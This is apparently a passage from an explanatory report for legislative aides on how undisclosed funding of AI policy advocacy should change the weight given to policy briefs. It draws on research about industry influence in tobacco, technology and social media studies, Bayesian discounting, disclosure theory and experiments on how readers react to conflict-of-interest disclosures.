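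The study covered the agencies' discussions of the rules but not the legal text, where a single changed word can matter more than a page of explanation. The results therefore show that officials noticed these companies, but not that the companies got the rules they wanted. A company that cares a great deal about a rule might also write a better comment and meet officials as well as call on its grantees, so the grantees may not be the reason officials noticed it. Controlling for each company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the results, but the lobbying records don't show which rule the lobbyists discussed.

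Companies gave roughly $250 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what Bertrand and colleagues estimate the companies spent lobbying the same agencies. Most of that money may have had nothing to do with the rules. A companion study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

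The data cover only gifts made through company foundations, so they leave out direct company donations and gifts from executives. Data like these would omit most of the AI money that has become public, including Anthropic's $40 million and the Brockmans' $25 million. If companies use less visible routes when they most want to hide a gift, as Bertrand and colleagues suspect, the study understates the problem.

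### Research on technology

Technology companies have used grantees in much the same way. When AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, a homeless shelter in Louisiana and GLAAD, a gay rights organisation, were among those who wrote to the federal regulator in support. Both had received money from AT&T's foundation, the shelter five months before the companies announced the deal. Neither mentioned this in its letter. After GLAAD's funding became public, its president and six board members resigned.

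Most systematic work on technology concerns academic research, which advisers cite in their briefs. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with staff at Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recently enough for the journal's rules to apply.

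They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. For a third of the papers handled by academic editors, the editor also had a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie.

The 49% includes any paper with at least one author who has a tie, and having once written a paper with a Google researcher counts as a tie. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had one. But public records miss many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public sources had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

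The study found that papers with ties to the companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. The first subject tends to put the responsibility on users, and the second on companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether companies drew scientists towards one subject or supported those who had already chosen it. The study also did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies.

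Social media papers with industry ties also received about twice as much attention as those without, including in policy documents. An aide who reads the best-known papers will therefore see a larger share with industry ties than there is in the field as a whole.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for a way a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone. The company supports scientists whose methods tend to produce results it welcomes, and doesn't interfere with their work. Their careers prosper, and their methods spread. A related tactic is to pay for sound research on other causes of a harm linked to the company's products. Coca-Cola funded work linking obesity to lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer.

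The essay also compares the statistical standards in studies of Facebook. A study by Meta's researchers used a lenient 10% significance threshold to report benefits to users' well-being. A joint study by Meta and academics found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. It treated that result as not significant after a correction raised the probability of it arising by chance from 1.5% to 7.6%, which is still below the 10% threshold. Such corrections are normal when researchers test many outcomes at once, so the comparison is better evidence of how much discretion researchers have than of anyone abusing it.

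Researchers have so far counted funding ties in AI without measuring their effect on conclusions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

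In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined authors' employers rather than their funders. They studied 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28% had at least one author at a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. The field's main association does not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple statement or checkbox at submission.

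Most of these papers are technical, and a company's name on a paper about translation methods, for example, need not concern legislators. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that is more relevant to policy. It found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Nobody has yet sorted those papers by conclusion and compared their authors' ties, as Barnes and Bero did for papers on passive smoking.

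### How far the comparison with AI goes

The measured differences range from very large to barely detectable, partly because the studies measured different things. The gap of 81 percentage points between tobacco reviewers reflects both selection and persuasion, and it comes from an industry that wanted a specific answer to a single question. *Hall of Mirrors* reports a change of a few hundredths of a standard deviation after a recent grant, averaged over thousands of companies and charities, most of which probably had no arrangement. An aide cannot apply either number to a brief on AI audits.

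Some patterns recur often enough in tobacco, climate and technology that they are likely to appear in AI policy too. Funders in all three fields favoured people who already agreed with them, which is cheaper and safer than bribery. They also supported work on questions whose answers suited them, and let others speak for them when their own names would have weakened the message. Research on drugs and medical devices also tends to favour its sponsors.

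Foundations as well as companies can influence the advice a legislature receives without altering any of the studies. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe can send legislators a large number of studies on that risk, and a company facing lawsuits over its chatbots could send them as many on parental supervision. In either case, the legislators' aides should ask which subjects are missing as well as whether the studies are sound.

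The comparison with tobacco is limited first because the AI industry is divided over regulation. Cigarette makers agreed that smoking restrictions were bad for them, so readers who knew the tobacco industry had funded a piece of advice could tell which way it would probably lean. Readers cannot infer this from AI industry funding alone, because some AI companies and investors pay for advocacy of stricter rules and others for advocacy of looser ones.

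This rivalry should help lawmakers, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It helps less when funders are hidden, since lawmakers may mistake two briefs from one funder for independent opinions. It also fails where the rivals agree. For example, if every large developer would benefit from a rule that small competitors could not afford to follow, no large developer has much reason to fund the case against it.

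Tobacco also differs from AI because the dispute over passive smoking was about present harm, and better studies settled it. We can therefore say now that the industry's authors were wrong in their reviews. Much of the argument over AI is about what future systems will do or what a rule will cost once it is in force. If a brief predicts that audits will delay new models by six months, or that a model will help someone build a biological weapon within three years, nobody can check the forecast before the vote, so readers can't tell a slanted forecast from an honest mistake.

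Funding is at least as likely to affect forecasts that depend on judgement as claims that can be checked now, because judgement leaves an adviser more room to lean towards a funder without noticing. The same brief may also contain checkable claims, such as what an audit costs today or what a model did in a published test. But AI companies, like social media companies, often hold the best data and can decide which outsiders see it.

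Apart from Brulle's work on conservative foundations, nearly all of these studies concern corporate money. They offer little evidence about donors like Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pay for work on AI risk largely because they believe in it. Such donors very likely select groups that already agree with them, since people with strong beliefs look for others who share them. Nobody has measured whether these grants also change what the groups say.

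## Deciding how much to discount advice

Some people think funding is never a reason to discount advice. In their view, an argument is sound or unsound whoever paid for it, and asking about the funder is a way to avoid answering the argument. They are right about the claims in a typical brief that the aide could check without trusting the group.

### Where the funder matters and where it doesn't

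The brief against outside audits might quote the bill's definition of a developer and point out that it covers universities, which the aide can check by reading the bill. It might also count the companies affected, using a public data set and a spreadsheet that a legislative analyst can rerun. Accepting a mathematical proof takes even less trust, because every step is on the page. Discounting claims like these because of their funding would only make the aide's judgement worse.

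Economists call information that a reader can verify "hard", and the rest "soft". In *Astroturf*, Lyon and Maxwell (2004) argue that a company often can't convey soft information believably, because it wants the mildest possible rule whatever the facts are.

A policy brief usually contains a lot of soft information. The brief on audits may predict that they would delay new models by six months, which nobody can check before the vote. It may rely on a survey of developers that the group has not published. It may cite four of 30 studies, and the aide could confirm that all four are accurate without learning what the other 26 found. Other claims could be checked in principle, but not by an aide with two days and no training in computer science.

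A funder can use a sound study to mislead people. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) reports that tobacco companies promoted asbestos research, including work by Wilhelm Hueper, who convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. A reader who judged his work only on its merits would have found it sound, without noticing that the industry was using it to distract from cigarettes.

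A group's decision to lobby can also be informative, but secret funding can make it less so. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, an official has to decide how strictly to regulate a new factory without knowing whether it will do much harm. A local group knows, and leans towards lenient rules. Because lobbying is expensive, the group lobbies only when the harm is low, so the official can infer the level of harm from whether the group lobbies. If the company secretly pays the group to lobby even when the harm is high, the official can no longer learn anything from the lobbying. The official then chooses a moderate rule, which is too strict for a harmless factory and too lax for a harmful one.

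### Working out the discount

For soft claims, the aide can estimate a discount with **Bayes' rule**, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose another group sends a brief in favour of the audit bill. Before reading it, the aide thinks the bill has a 0.5 probability of reducing harm. The group may be independent, or it may serve a funder who would profit from the bill, such as a firm that sells audits.

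Suppose an independent group would endorse the bill with probability 0.8 if it reduced harm and 0.2 if it didn't. A group serving the interested funder would endorse it with probability 0.99 if it reduced harm and 0.80 if it didn't. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. If *p* is the probability before the endorsement, *a* the chance of an endorsement when the bill reduces harm, and *b* the chance when it doesn't, the new probability is

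*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

It may be easier to imagine 2,000 bills, of which 1,000 would reduce harm and 1,000 would not.

| Who endorses the bill | Endorsements of the 1,000 bills that reduce harm | Endorsements of the 1,000 that don't | Probability that an endorsed bill reduces harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent group | 800 | 200 | 0.80 |
| A group with an undisclosed funder, 10% likely to be interested | 819 | 260 | 0.76 |
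| A group with an undisclosed funder, 40% likely to be interested | 876 | 440 | 0.67 |
| A group serving an interested funder | 990 | 800 | 0.55 |

The interested funder's group endorses nearly every good bill but also most of the bad ones, so its endorsement is weak evidence that a bill is good. The rows for undisclosed funders are weighted averages. For example, 876 is 60% of 800 plus 40% of 990.

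Even if the two undisclosed groups sent the same brief, the aide should believe one less than the other, but only because interested funders are more common among groups of its kind. The size of the discount for an unnamed funder should depend on this frequency, called the base rate.

An endorsement makes it more likely that a group has an interested funder, because such groups endorse more often. They make up 40% of the groups in the third row but supply 716 of its 1,316 endorsements, or 54%. An aide who averaged 0.80 and 0.55 in the ratio 60 to 40 would get 0.70, which is slightly too high.

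The base rate matters less if funders have little effect on what groups say. If groups with interested funders endorsed 820 of the good bills and 250 of the bad ones, an endorsement from a group certain to have such a funder would still leave a 0.77 probability that the bill is good. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two quantities, how common conflicts are and how much bias to expect from one, and estimates readers' average discount for a conflicted economics paper at 39%.

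Research on passive smoking suggests how large the bias can be. Reviewers with tobacco ties had a 0.94 probability of endorsing the false claim that passive smoking is harmless, higher than the 0.80 invented for the example. Tobacco is an extreme case, though, and an aide who applied its figures to every company would discount their advice too much.

The closest published figure for the base rate is the 42% of social media papers that had undeclared industry ties, though that count includes weak ties. An aide's office could also keep its own count. If it recorded 20 groups that did not name their funders, and eight turned out to have a funder with a stake in the bill, 40% would be a reasonable starting estimate. Such a count will probably be too high, because journalists are more likely to expose the embarrassing cases.

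The base rate of interested funders among undisclosed ones should also vary from bill to bill. *Theoretical Light in Empirical Darkness*, by Jia, Markus and Werner, treats hiding as a choice companies make when conditions favour it, for instance by having a think tank lobby for them. An undisclosed funder is therefore more likely to have an interest in the bill when a company has a lot of money at stake and its open support would hurt the cause.

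### Advice against the funder's interest

If the group that serves the audit firm opposes the audit bill, the probability that the bill reduces harm falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, because in the example the group would oppose only 10 of the 1,000 good bills but 200 of the 1,000 bad ones. Opposition from an independent group would lower the probability only to 0.20. A statement against interest is persuasive because the group had a reason to say the opposite.

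The aide can give this extra weight only if they know who the funder is. If a group with an undisclosed funder opposes the bill, and the chance of an interested funder is 40%, the probability falls to about 0.18, almost the same as for an independent group. An honest group that hides its funder therefore loses the extra weight, because readers can't tell when it has gone against its own sponsor. When the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic, readers could give the attack extra weight because they could find out that an early Anthropic investor had paid for much of the centre's work.

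A statement can serve a funder's interest while appearing to go against it. A large AI developer that already pays for audits may seem to be accepting a burden when it endorses compulsory ones, even if the requirement would mostly burden rivals that don't. Leading the Future's support for the weakened RAISE Act could likewise look like a concession. The aide should compare the advice with what the funder could realistically have got instead.

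Secret donations can also make a funder's public sacrifices less convincing. *Dark Money and Politician Learning* (Schnakenberg and Turner, 2023) models donors who want to convince a politician that a policy is good. If every gift is public, a donor can show that it really believes in the policy by spending money in a way that hurts its own electoral interests. If secret gifts are possible, the donor might be offsetting that sacrifice with hidden money, so the politician needs to see a larger sacrifice to be convinced, even from donors who are hiding nothing.

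The same worry applies to policy advice. When OpenAI called for binding safety rules, the super PAC Leading the Future was still supporting opponents of regulation. OpenAI denies directing the super PAC's spending, but because that spending was public, an aide could consider it when weighing OpenAI's statement. The aide couldn't have done so if the money had gone to a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

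### Whether to read silence as the worst case

An argument that economists call **unravelling** implies that the aide should assume the worst about any group that won't name its funders. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a paper published the same year, made the argument about sellers who know how good their products are.

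Suppose five think tanks get 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their income from AI companies, and none of them discloses its share. A reader who knows only the range assumes an average of 50%. That makes the think tanks at 0% and 25% look worse than they are, so they publish their figures. The remaining three average 75%, so the one at 50% publishes too. The last two average 87.5%, so the one at 75% also publishes. Only the think tank at 100% gains nothing by publishing, and readers can infer its figure from its silence.

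*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the argument assumes disclosures are truthful and disclosing has no downsides. Policy groups often don't meet these conditions. A group can mislead with a partial truth, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition did by naming OpenAI only in small print. Disclosure can also have downsides, for example if a group has promised its donors privacy or the donors fear harassment.

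When independent groups have innocent reasons for not disclosing their funders, what readers can infer from a group's silence depends on how many independent groups stay silent. Suppose 40 out of 100 groups have a funder with a stake in the policy and none of them discloses it, while the other 60 are independent.

| How many of the 60 independent groups are also silent | Share of silent groups that have an interested funder | Probability that the bill reduces harm, after a silent group endorses it |
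|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 87% | 0.57 |
| 30 | 57% | 0.63 |
| All 60 | 40% | 0.67 |

The top row is the outcome that unravelling predicts. In the bottom row nobody discloses, so the aide learns nothing from silence and keeps the original base rate. US policy groups are somewhere in between, since many independent groups publish their donors and many do not. As more groups publish, the aide can reasonably become more suspicious of the rest.

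The aide can learn more from a group's silence by asking whether any AI company paid for the brief, which the group can answer without breaking a promise to its donors. A group that refuses to answer therefore belongs nearer the top of the table than one that nobody has asked. A refusal still isn't proof that a company paid, because a group with a general policy of not commenting on donors, as Public First Action has, would refuse whether or not the answer was embarrassing.

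Unravelling also depends on suspicious readers, and experiments suggest that many readers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, whereas full unravelling would have led them to disclose everything except the very worst news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent. Players also stated what they expected the other side to do. Senders were right on average, and those who expected a trusting receiver withheld more.

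A legislator's aide gets much less feedback than those players could. The aide reads a brief, the vote takes place, and usually nobody tells the aide who paid for the brief. Aides are therefore likely to be too trusting by habit, and setting a base rate before reading should help.

In *Shining a Light on Firms' Political Connection*, Denes and Scanlon (2025) studied contributions by large US companies to groups that don't name their donors. The companies disclosed these contributions when they stood to lose more by not disclosing them. Unravelling therefore seems to work to some extent, but only if somebody makes companies worse off for staying silent. The companies also had something to gain from such giving, since those that contributed received more government contracts and subsidies.

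An office that can't question every group could question a few at random. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, spot checks can stop a company from secretly paying a group to lobby, but the official has to check more often when the company has more to gain from a milder rule. Checks become impractical when the group already agrees with the company so closely that a tiny payment would persuade it.

### Advisers who compete

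An aide who trusts neither side might hope to learn the truth by listening to both. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, sets out the conditions for this. Suppose a developer has invoices showing that an audit of a very large model cost $2 million, and an audit firm has invoices showing that most audits cost $200,000. Neither can forge an invoice, but each can leave out those that weaken its case. Each also has a reason to produce what the other omits, so an aide who believes the documents will get a fair picture of the costs without working out anyone's motives.

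This works only if the important facts can be proved and if, whenever the aide is about to make a mistake, someone with the evidence wants to correct it. A forecast can't be proved in advance, so the aide can't rely on competition to test it. Competition also fails if everyone who knows a fact prefers to hide it. If audits missed most dangerous behaviour, for example, neither the firms that sell audits nor the developers that use a passed audit to reassure customers would want to say so.

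Hearing from more advisers can leave a decision-maker worse informed. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* examines experts who pay for their own research and can hide results they dislike. If two such experts each expect the other to investigate, both may do less research. The decision-maker may therefore prefer to consult one biased expert, even when another with the opposite bias is available.

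A simpler problem with undisclosed funding is that two advisers may not be separate. *Hall of Mirrors* found that companies and the charities they had recently funded were more likely to comment on the same federal rules. Suppose two groups with undisclosed funders both endorse the audit bill, and each has a 40% chance of serving a funder with an interest in it. If they reached their views separately, the probability that the bill reduces harm rises to 0.80, the same as after one independent endorsement. If instead one hidden funder controls either both groups or neither, and makes one decision for both when it controls them, the probability rises only to 0.69, barely above the 0.67 that the aide had after reading the first brief.

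### True facts, chosen to mislead

Weatherall and colleagues studied what happens when an adviser never says anything false. They simulated scientists comparing a familiar treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. The scientists test whichever treatment they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research but listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist looks through all the results and shows the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

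In many runs the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became convinced that it was worse. The policymakers had seen too many of the studies in which the new treatment looked worse by chance, even though nobody had faked or suppressed a result.

Such studies can easily arise by chance. Suppose audited AI models are safer, and do better than unaudited ones in 55% of test scenarios. In a study of only ten scenarios, there is a 26% chance that the audited models will do better in fewer than half. If 40 teams each run a study of that size, about ten will get a result that seems to count against audits. A group could cite only those ten in a brief, with accurate footnotes. The chance of such a result falls to 13% with 100 scenarios per study, and to below one in a thousand with 1,000.

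Propagandists who pay for their own studies can exploit the same effect. If they can afford 1,000 trials, they do best to split them into many tiny studies and publish only those that support their position. But Weatherall and colleagues found that selecting from other people's work was often more effective as well as cheaper, particularly when many scientists were running small studies on a hard question. Research on the safety of AI models can easily fit that description.

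Policymakers in the simulation did better when they listened to more scientists and when the studies were larger. Repetition hurt them because they sometimes counted the same result twice, once from the scientist and again from the propagandist. The aide should therefore count the separate studies behind a set of briefs and ignore how often the briefs cite them. It is also worth asking the group how it searched for evidence and what it left out.

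When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who always reported one result for each treatment, the policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked results at random. A committee that invites one witness for audits and one against may have the same effect if most of the evidence is on one side. This need not contradict Milgrom and Roberts' result, because their competing parties could between them put all the relevant evidence in front of the decision-maker, while the journalist passes on only two results at a time.

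The simulated policymakers never suspected that anyone had selected the results they saw, so they were more naive than a careful aide would be. Greater suspicion has risks too. Weatherall and colleagues cite related work in which seemingly sensible rules for distrusting unreliable sources left a community permanently divided.

### When somebody wants the aide to doubt a group

A group's opponents have a reason to encourage policymakers to discount its advice, since the discount can decide whether a bill survives. *Merchants of Doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) models a policymaker who hears from an environmental group that may be moderate or radical. A moderate group lobbies only if a problem is serious, while a radical one always lobbies. Passing a law takes time and effort, so the policymaker acts only if they are confident enough that the problem is serious. A company that wants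 no law can therefore prevent one by raising enough suspicion that the group is radical, without having to convince the policymaker that it is.

In their example, the policymaker starts with a 10% suspicion that the group is radical. The company pays for a rigged investigation, which always finds a radical group radical but also finds a moderate group radical half the time. Although the policymaker knows it is rigged, a finding of "radical" raises the suspicion to 18%, and the investigation will produce that finding 55% of the time. If the policymaker gives up on the law at any suspicion above 15%, the company has a better than even chance of stopping it, even though the group is probably moderate.

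The investigation has this effect only because the company commits to publishing the result either way and half of all moderate groups get a clean report. If every investigation found the group "radical", the suspicion would stay at 10%. When someone accuses a group of having a hidden sponsor, the aide should ask whether the accuser would have reported finding nothing. OpenAI reported that the fake accounts had little reach, which counts in its favour. A lobbyist who alleges foreign money behind every opponent gives the aide no reason to change their mind about any of them.

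Companies often can't make such a commitment. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon show that a company can get the same result by creating a think tank to oppose the environmental group and staffing it with a mix of moderates and extremists. The policymaker can't tell whether the think tank's objections reflect the facts or its bias, so they raise some doubt but don't settle the question. A sponsor may therefore want policymakers to be unsure where its group stands.

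Hidden funding can serve a similar purpose in elections. In *Dark Money and Voter Learning*, Schnakenberg, Schumock and Turner model a donor with extreme views who advertises a candidate's competence. Voters who know who paid for the advertisement conclude that the candidate is probably more extreme than they had thought. If the donor is hidden, voters still learn that the candidate is competent but get no warning about the candidate's views.

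### Three common errors

Readers can easily **discount twice** for the same reason. An aide who has used the 40% base rate to reach a probability of 0.67 may then lower it to 0.55 because the group could be working for an audit firm, even though the calculation already allowed for that possibility. This can also happen when one colleague discounts a brief in a memo and another discounts the memo. Writing down the reason for the probability along with the figure helps. If the aide later verifies one of the brief's claims independently, they should remove the discount from that claim.

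People also tend to **discount only their opponents' advice**. Suppose the aide receives two briefs from groups with undisclosed funders, one for the audit bill and one against it, and each group has a 40% chance of serving a funder with a stake in its position. The briefs should cancel out and leave the probability at 0.5. If the aide likes the bill and so discounts only the brief against it, the probability rises to 0.67, even though the evidence was balanced. The aide can guard against this by setting the discount from the funding record before reading what the group recommends, or by imagining that the same group, with the same gaps in its donor list, had recommended the opposite.

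The most serious error is to treat a discount as a refutation. In the example, an endorsement from a group known to serve an interested funder still raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55. Discounting moves the aide back towards what they believed before reading the brief, and should not move them past it. If an AI company secretly paid for the brief against audits, the brief's forecast of a six-month delay loses most of its weight, but the aide has not learned that the delay will be short and still needs an estimate from another source.

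The content of a brief can count against its conclusion. If a well-funded group with every reason to find good evidence can offer only two small studies and an anecdote, an aide may reasonably suspect that better evidence does not exist.

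## How readers respond when funding is disclosed

Disclosing a brief's funder helps an aide only if the aide adjusts their trust in the brief by roughly the right amount, and few people calculate that adjustment. In experiments, researchers have disclosed the funder of a piece of advice to economists, doctors, peer reviewers and voters, then measured how their opinions changed. Some participants cut their trust by half, while others ignored the disclosure.

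### Economists and the US public

The 39% discount for a conflicted economics paper comes from the broadest of these experiments. In autumn 2023, Barrios and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American adults and two groups of economists, one from leading research networks and one from the rest of the profession. Each participant read nine short vignettes and rated how much they believed the finding in each. They then learned about a possible conflict of interest, such as a consulting fee from a company with a stake in the result, and said how it changed their belief.

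Trust fell by 28% on average. In the economics vignettes, it fell by 34% among the public and 25% among the leading economists. The size of the drop varied greatly with the kind of conflict.

| What participants learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| An interested company paid the author a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| An interested company paid the author a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
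| The author, who found that chief executives are underpaid, was seeking a seat on a company board | −42% |
| The study relied on a company's private data | −20% |
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication | −52% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review the paper | +12% |

A fee 100 times larger reduced trust in the author by only seven more percentage points. Barrios and colleagues infer that readers worry less about authors selling their conclusions than about authors unconsciously favouring a sponsor. Another possible explanation is that each participant saw only one amount and had nothing to compare it with. The amount mattered more for research grants, at least to the leading economists, whose trust fell by 21% for a $10,000 grant and 32% for a $1 million one.

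A data owner's right to review the paper reduced trust more than any payment did. When the owner waived that right, economists' trust rose by about 20%, while the public's barely changed. Economists may know better how a data owner can use such a right. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from Uber, where executives feared that giving an academic data for an independent study would mean losing "editorial control". A senior employee reassured them that the risk was low, because Uber could work with the academic on framing the study and "we also decide what data we share with him".

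The economists were more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. Financial economists lowered their trust in a paper on a trading strategy by 15% when its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, while specialists in competition and industry lowered theirs by 36%. For a paper on supermarket mergers by a paid expert witness, the financial economists lowered their trust more. For the same reason, an aide who used to work at an AI company might ask a colleague with a different background to review that company's grants.

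Only 2% of the economists said yes when asked whether economists in general disclose their conflicts adequately, though another 43% said "mostly". When asked about their own disclosures, 78% said yes.

### Separating how common conflicts are from how much they bias

Readers already partly suspect a conflict of interest before it is disclosed, so the drop in trust after disclosure understates how much less they value a conflicted paper. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a model in which a paper's value is how much it can change a reader's mind.

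Suppose a paper known to be free of conflicts is worth 100 and one with a known conflict is worth 61. If 39% of papers have a conflict and readers can't tell which, an unlabelled paper is worth about 85. A reader who then learns of a conflict drops from 85 to 61, which is the 28% fall in trust. The drop from 100 to 61 is the 39% discount. (It is a coincidence that the discount and the share of conflicted papers are both 39%.) If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, the formula is

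discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*)).

The independent author in this example loses 15 points because of other people's conflicts, and can recover them only by convincing readers that there is nothing to disclose.

The share of conflicted papers comes from articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2019 and 2023. The model assumes that readers expected the same share, which is plausible for economists but doubtful for the public. The discount would be 28% if readers had expected no conflicts, and 49% if they had expected conflicts in 60% of papers.

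The 28% figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement. Participants chose phrases to describe how much a disclosure changed their trust, and the researchers converted "somewhat" to 20% and "seriously" to 50%. When they asked a language model to do the same conversion, it chose 50% and 75%. The ranking of conflicts is therefore more reliable than the estimated effect of any one of them.

### Whether the discount is too large

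Barrios and colleagues pooled 53 articles on industry funding and bias in medical research to see whether such distrust is deserved. The odds of a result that favored the manufacturer were 1.39 times as high when the study had industry ties. If an independent study has a 50% chance of producing such a result, a study with industry ties has a 58% chance.

The chance varies widely around the pooled figure, depending on the type of study. On the same assumption, it is 56% for randomised trials (which leave researchers relatively little discretion), 67% for studies of whether a drug is worth its cost, and 96% for observational studies. A brief that forecasts the cost of AI audits resembles the cost studies more than the trials.

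Barrios and colleagues tested their model on central bank research, assuming that half the claims under study were true and that a sound study would detect a true effect 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the model gives a discount of only about 8% to 15% for the pooled medical bias, depending on how one defines the bias, and 31% to 45% for the observational studies. A reader who discounts every study by 39% is therefore too hard on a well-run trial but may be about right on less rigorous studies.

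People also seem to react less strongly in practice than in surveys. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between papers with and without conflicts of interest in two economics journals. They also cite a study of a reading list for family doctors, whose editors were 7% to 16.5% less likely to include a paper if its authors disclosed industry ties. Barrios and colleagues suggest that the editors may have held back for fear of offending influential authors, but the survey may also have exaggerated the reaction.

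The survey may overstate how much trust readers lose, because it questioned the same people before and after the disclosure (a within-subject design). Asking "how does this change your belief?" can lead people to report a change, especially when they know that the survey is about conflicts of interest. Barrios and colleagues argue that this knowledge could have had the opposite effect, by making people suspicious from the start and leaving less trust to lose. They found no significant difference between answers to earlier and later vignettes, which is mildly reassuring, but the introduction had told everyone the subject, so knowing it could have influenced every answer equally.

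The researchers have since designed a better test. In January 2026 they added a between-subject version, with 20,878 members of the US public, to their trial registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest* (Barrios and colleagues, 2026). Each person will rate a single vignette once, either with or without a disclosure, so nobody will have to say that they changed their mind. The effect will be the difference between the groups' average ratings. The registration set an end date of 15 March 2026 but contains no results. If the new estimate is much smaller than the public's 34%, the 39% discount will have to be reduced too.

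### Doctors and peer reviewers

In a well-known experiment, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012, *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*) gave 269 internal medicine specialists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. They varied the trials' rigour and disclosed funding. The doctors had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. But whatever a trial's quality, they rated it as less rigorous if a drug company had paid for it, and were about half as willing to prescribe the drug as when the US National Institutes of Health had paid.

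The doctors were right to consider the funder, since a sponsor could have influenced much that a summary leaves out. They had less justification for letting the funder's name change their opinion of a method whose description they could read themselves.

According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), these doctors also knew that the trials were fictional and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures. Other experiments have found weaker reactions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. They did not judge the trial less credible or less relevant when they learned that industry had funded it, although they were generally critical of the drug industry. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug company representatives found the trial more credible than their colleagues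 did. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

The best evidence on how experts respond to disclosure in their work comes from a medical journal. For more than three years, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* let researchers randomly choose which peer reviewers would see authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 real manuscripts. Seeing the declarations made no difference to any of the reviewers' quality ratings.

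In *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019), reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for them. But the average score they gave was 2.69, practically the same as the 2.67 they said they would otherwise have given. It made no difference whether the money came from a company or a government. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that the reviewers lacked clear guidance on how a conflict should affect their evaluation.

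Ignoring a declaration can be reasonable when a reviewer has the whole manuscript and can judge the methods directly. But reviewers can't check some choices, such as which analyses the authors tried and dropped, and the reviewers did not adjust for those either. They had a form to fill in, a deadline and no instructions about conflicts, much like an aide before a committee vote. In ordinary work, then, adjusting too little for conflicts looks like a bigger danger than adjusting too much.

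### Advisers who have disclosed

Disclosure can also change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of an adviser. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. Those advisers exaggerated, and did so much more when the estimators knew how the advisers were paid. The estimators allowed for some bias, but not nearly enough, so the disclosure left them worse off.

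Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers feel free to do so once they have warned the listener, which psychologists call **moral licensing**. They also expect the listener to discount their estimate, so they give a higher one.

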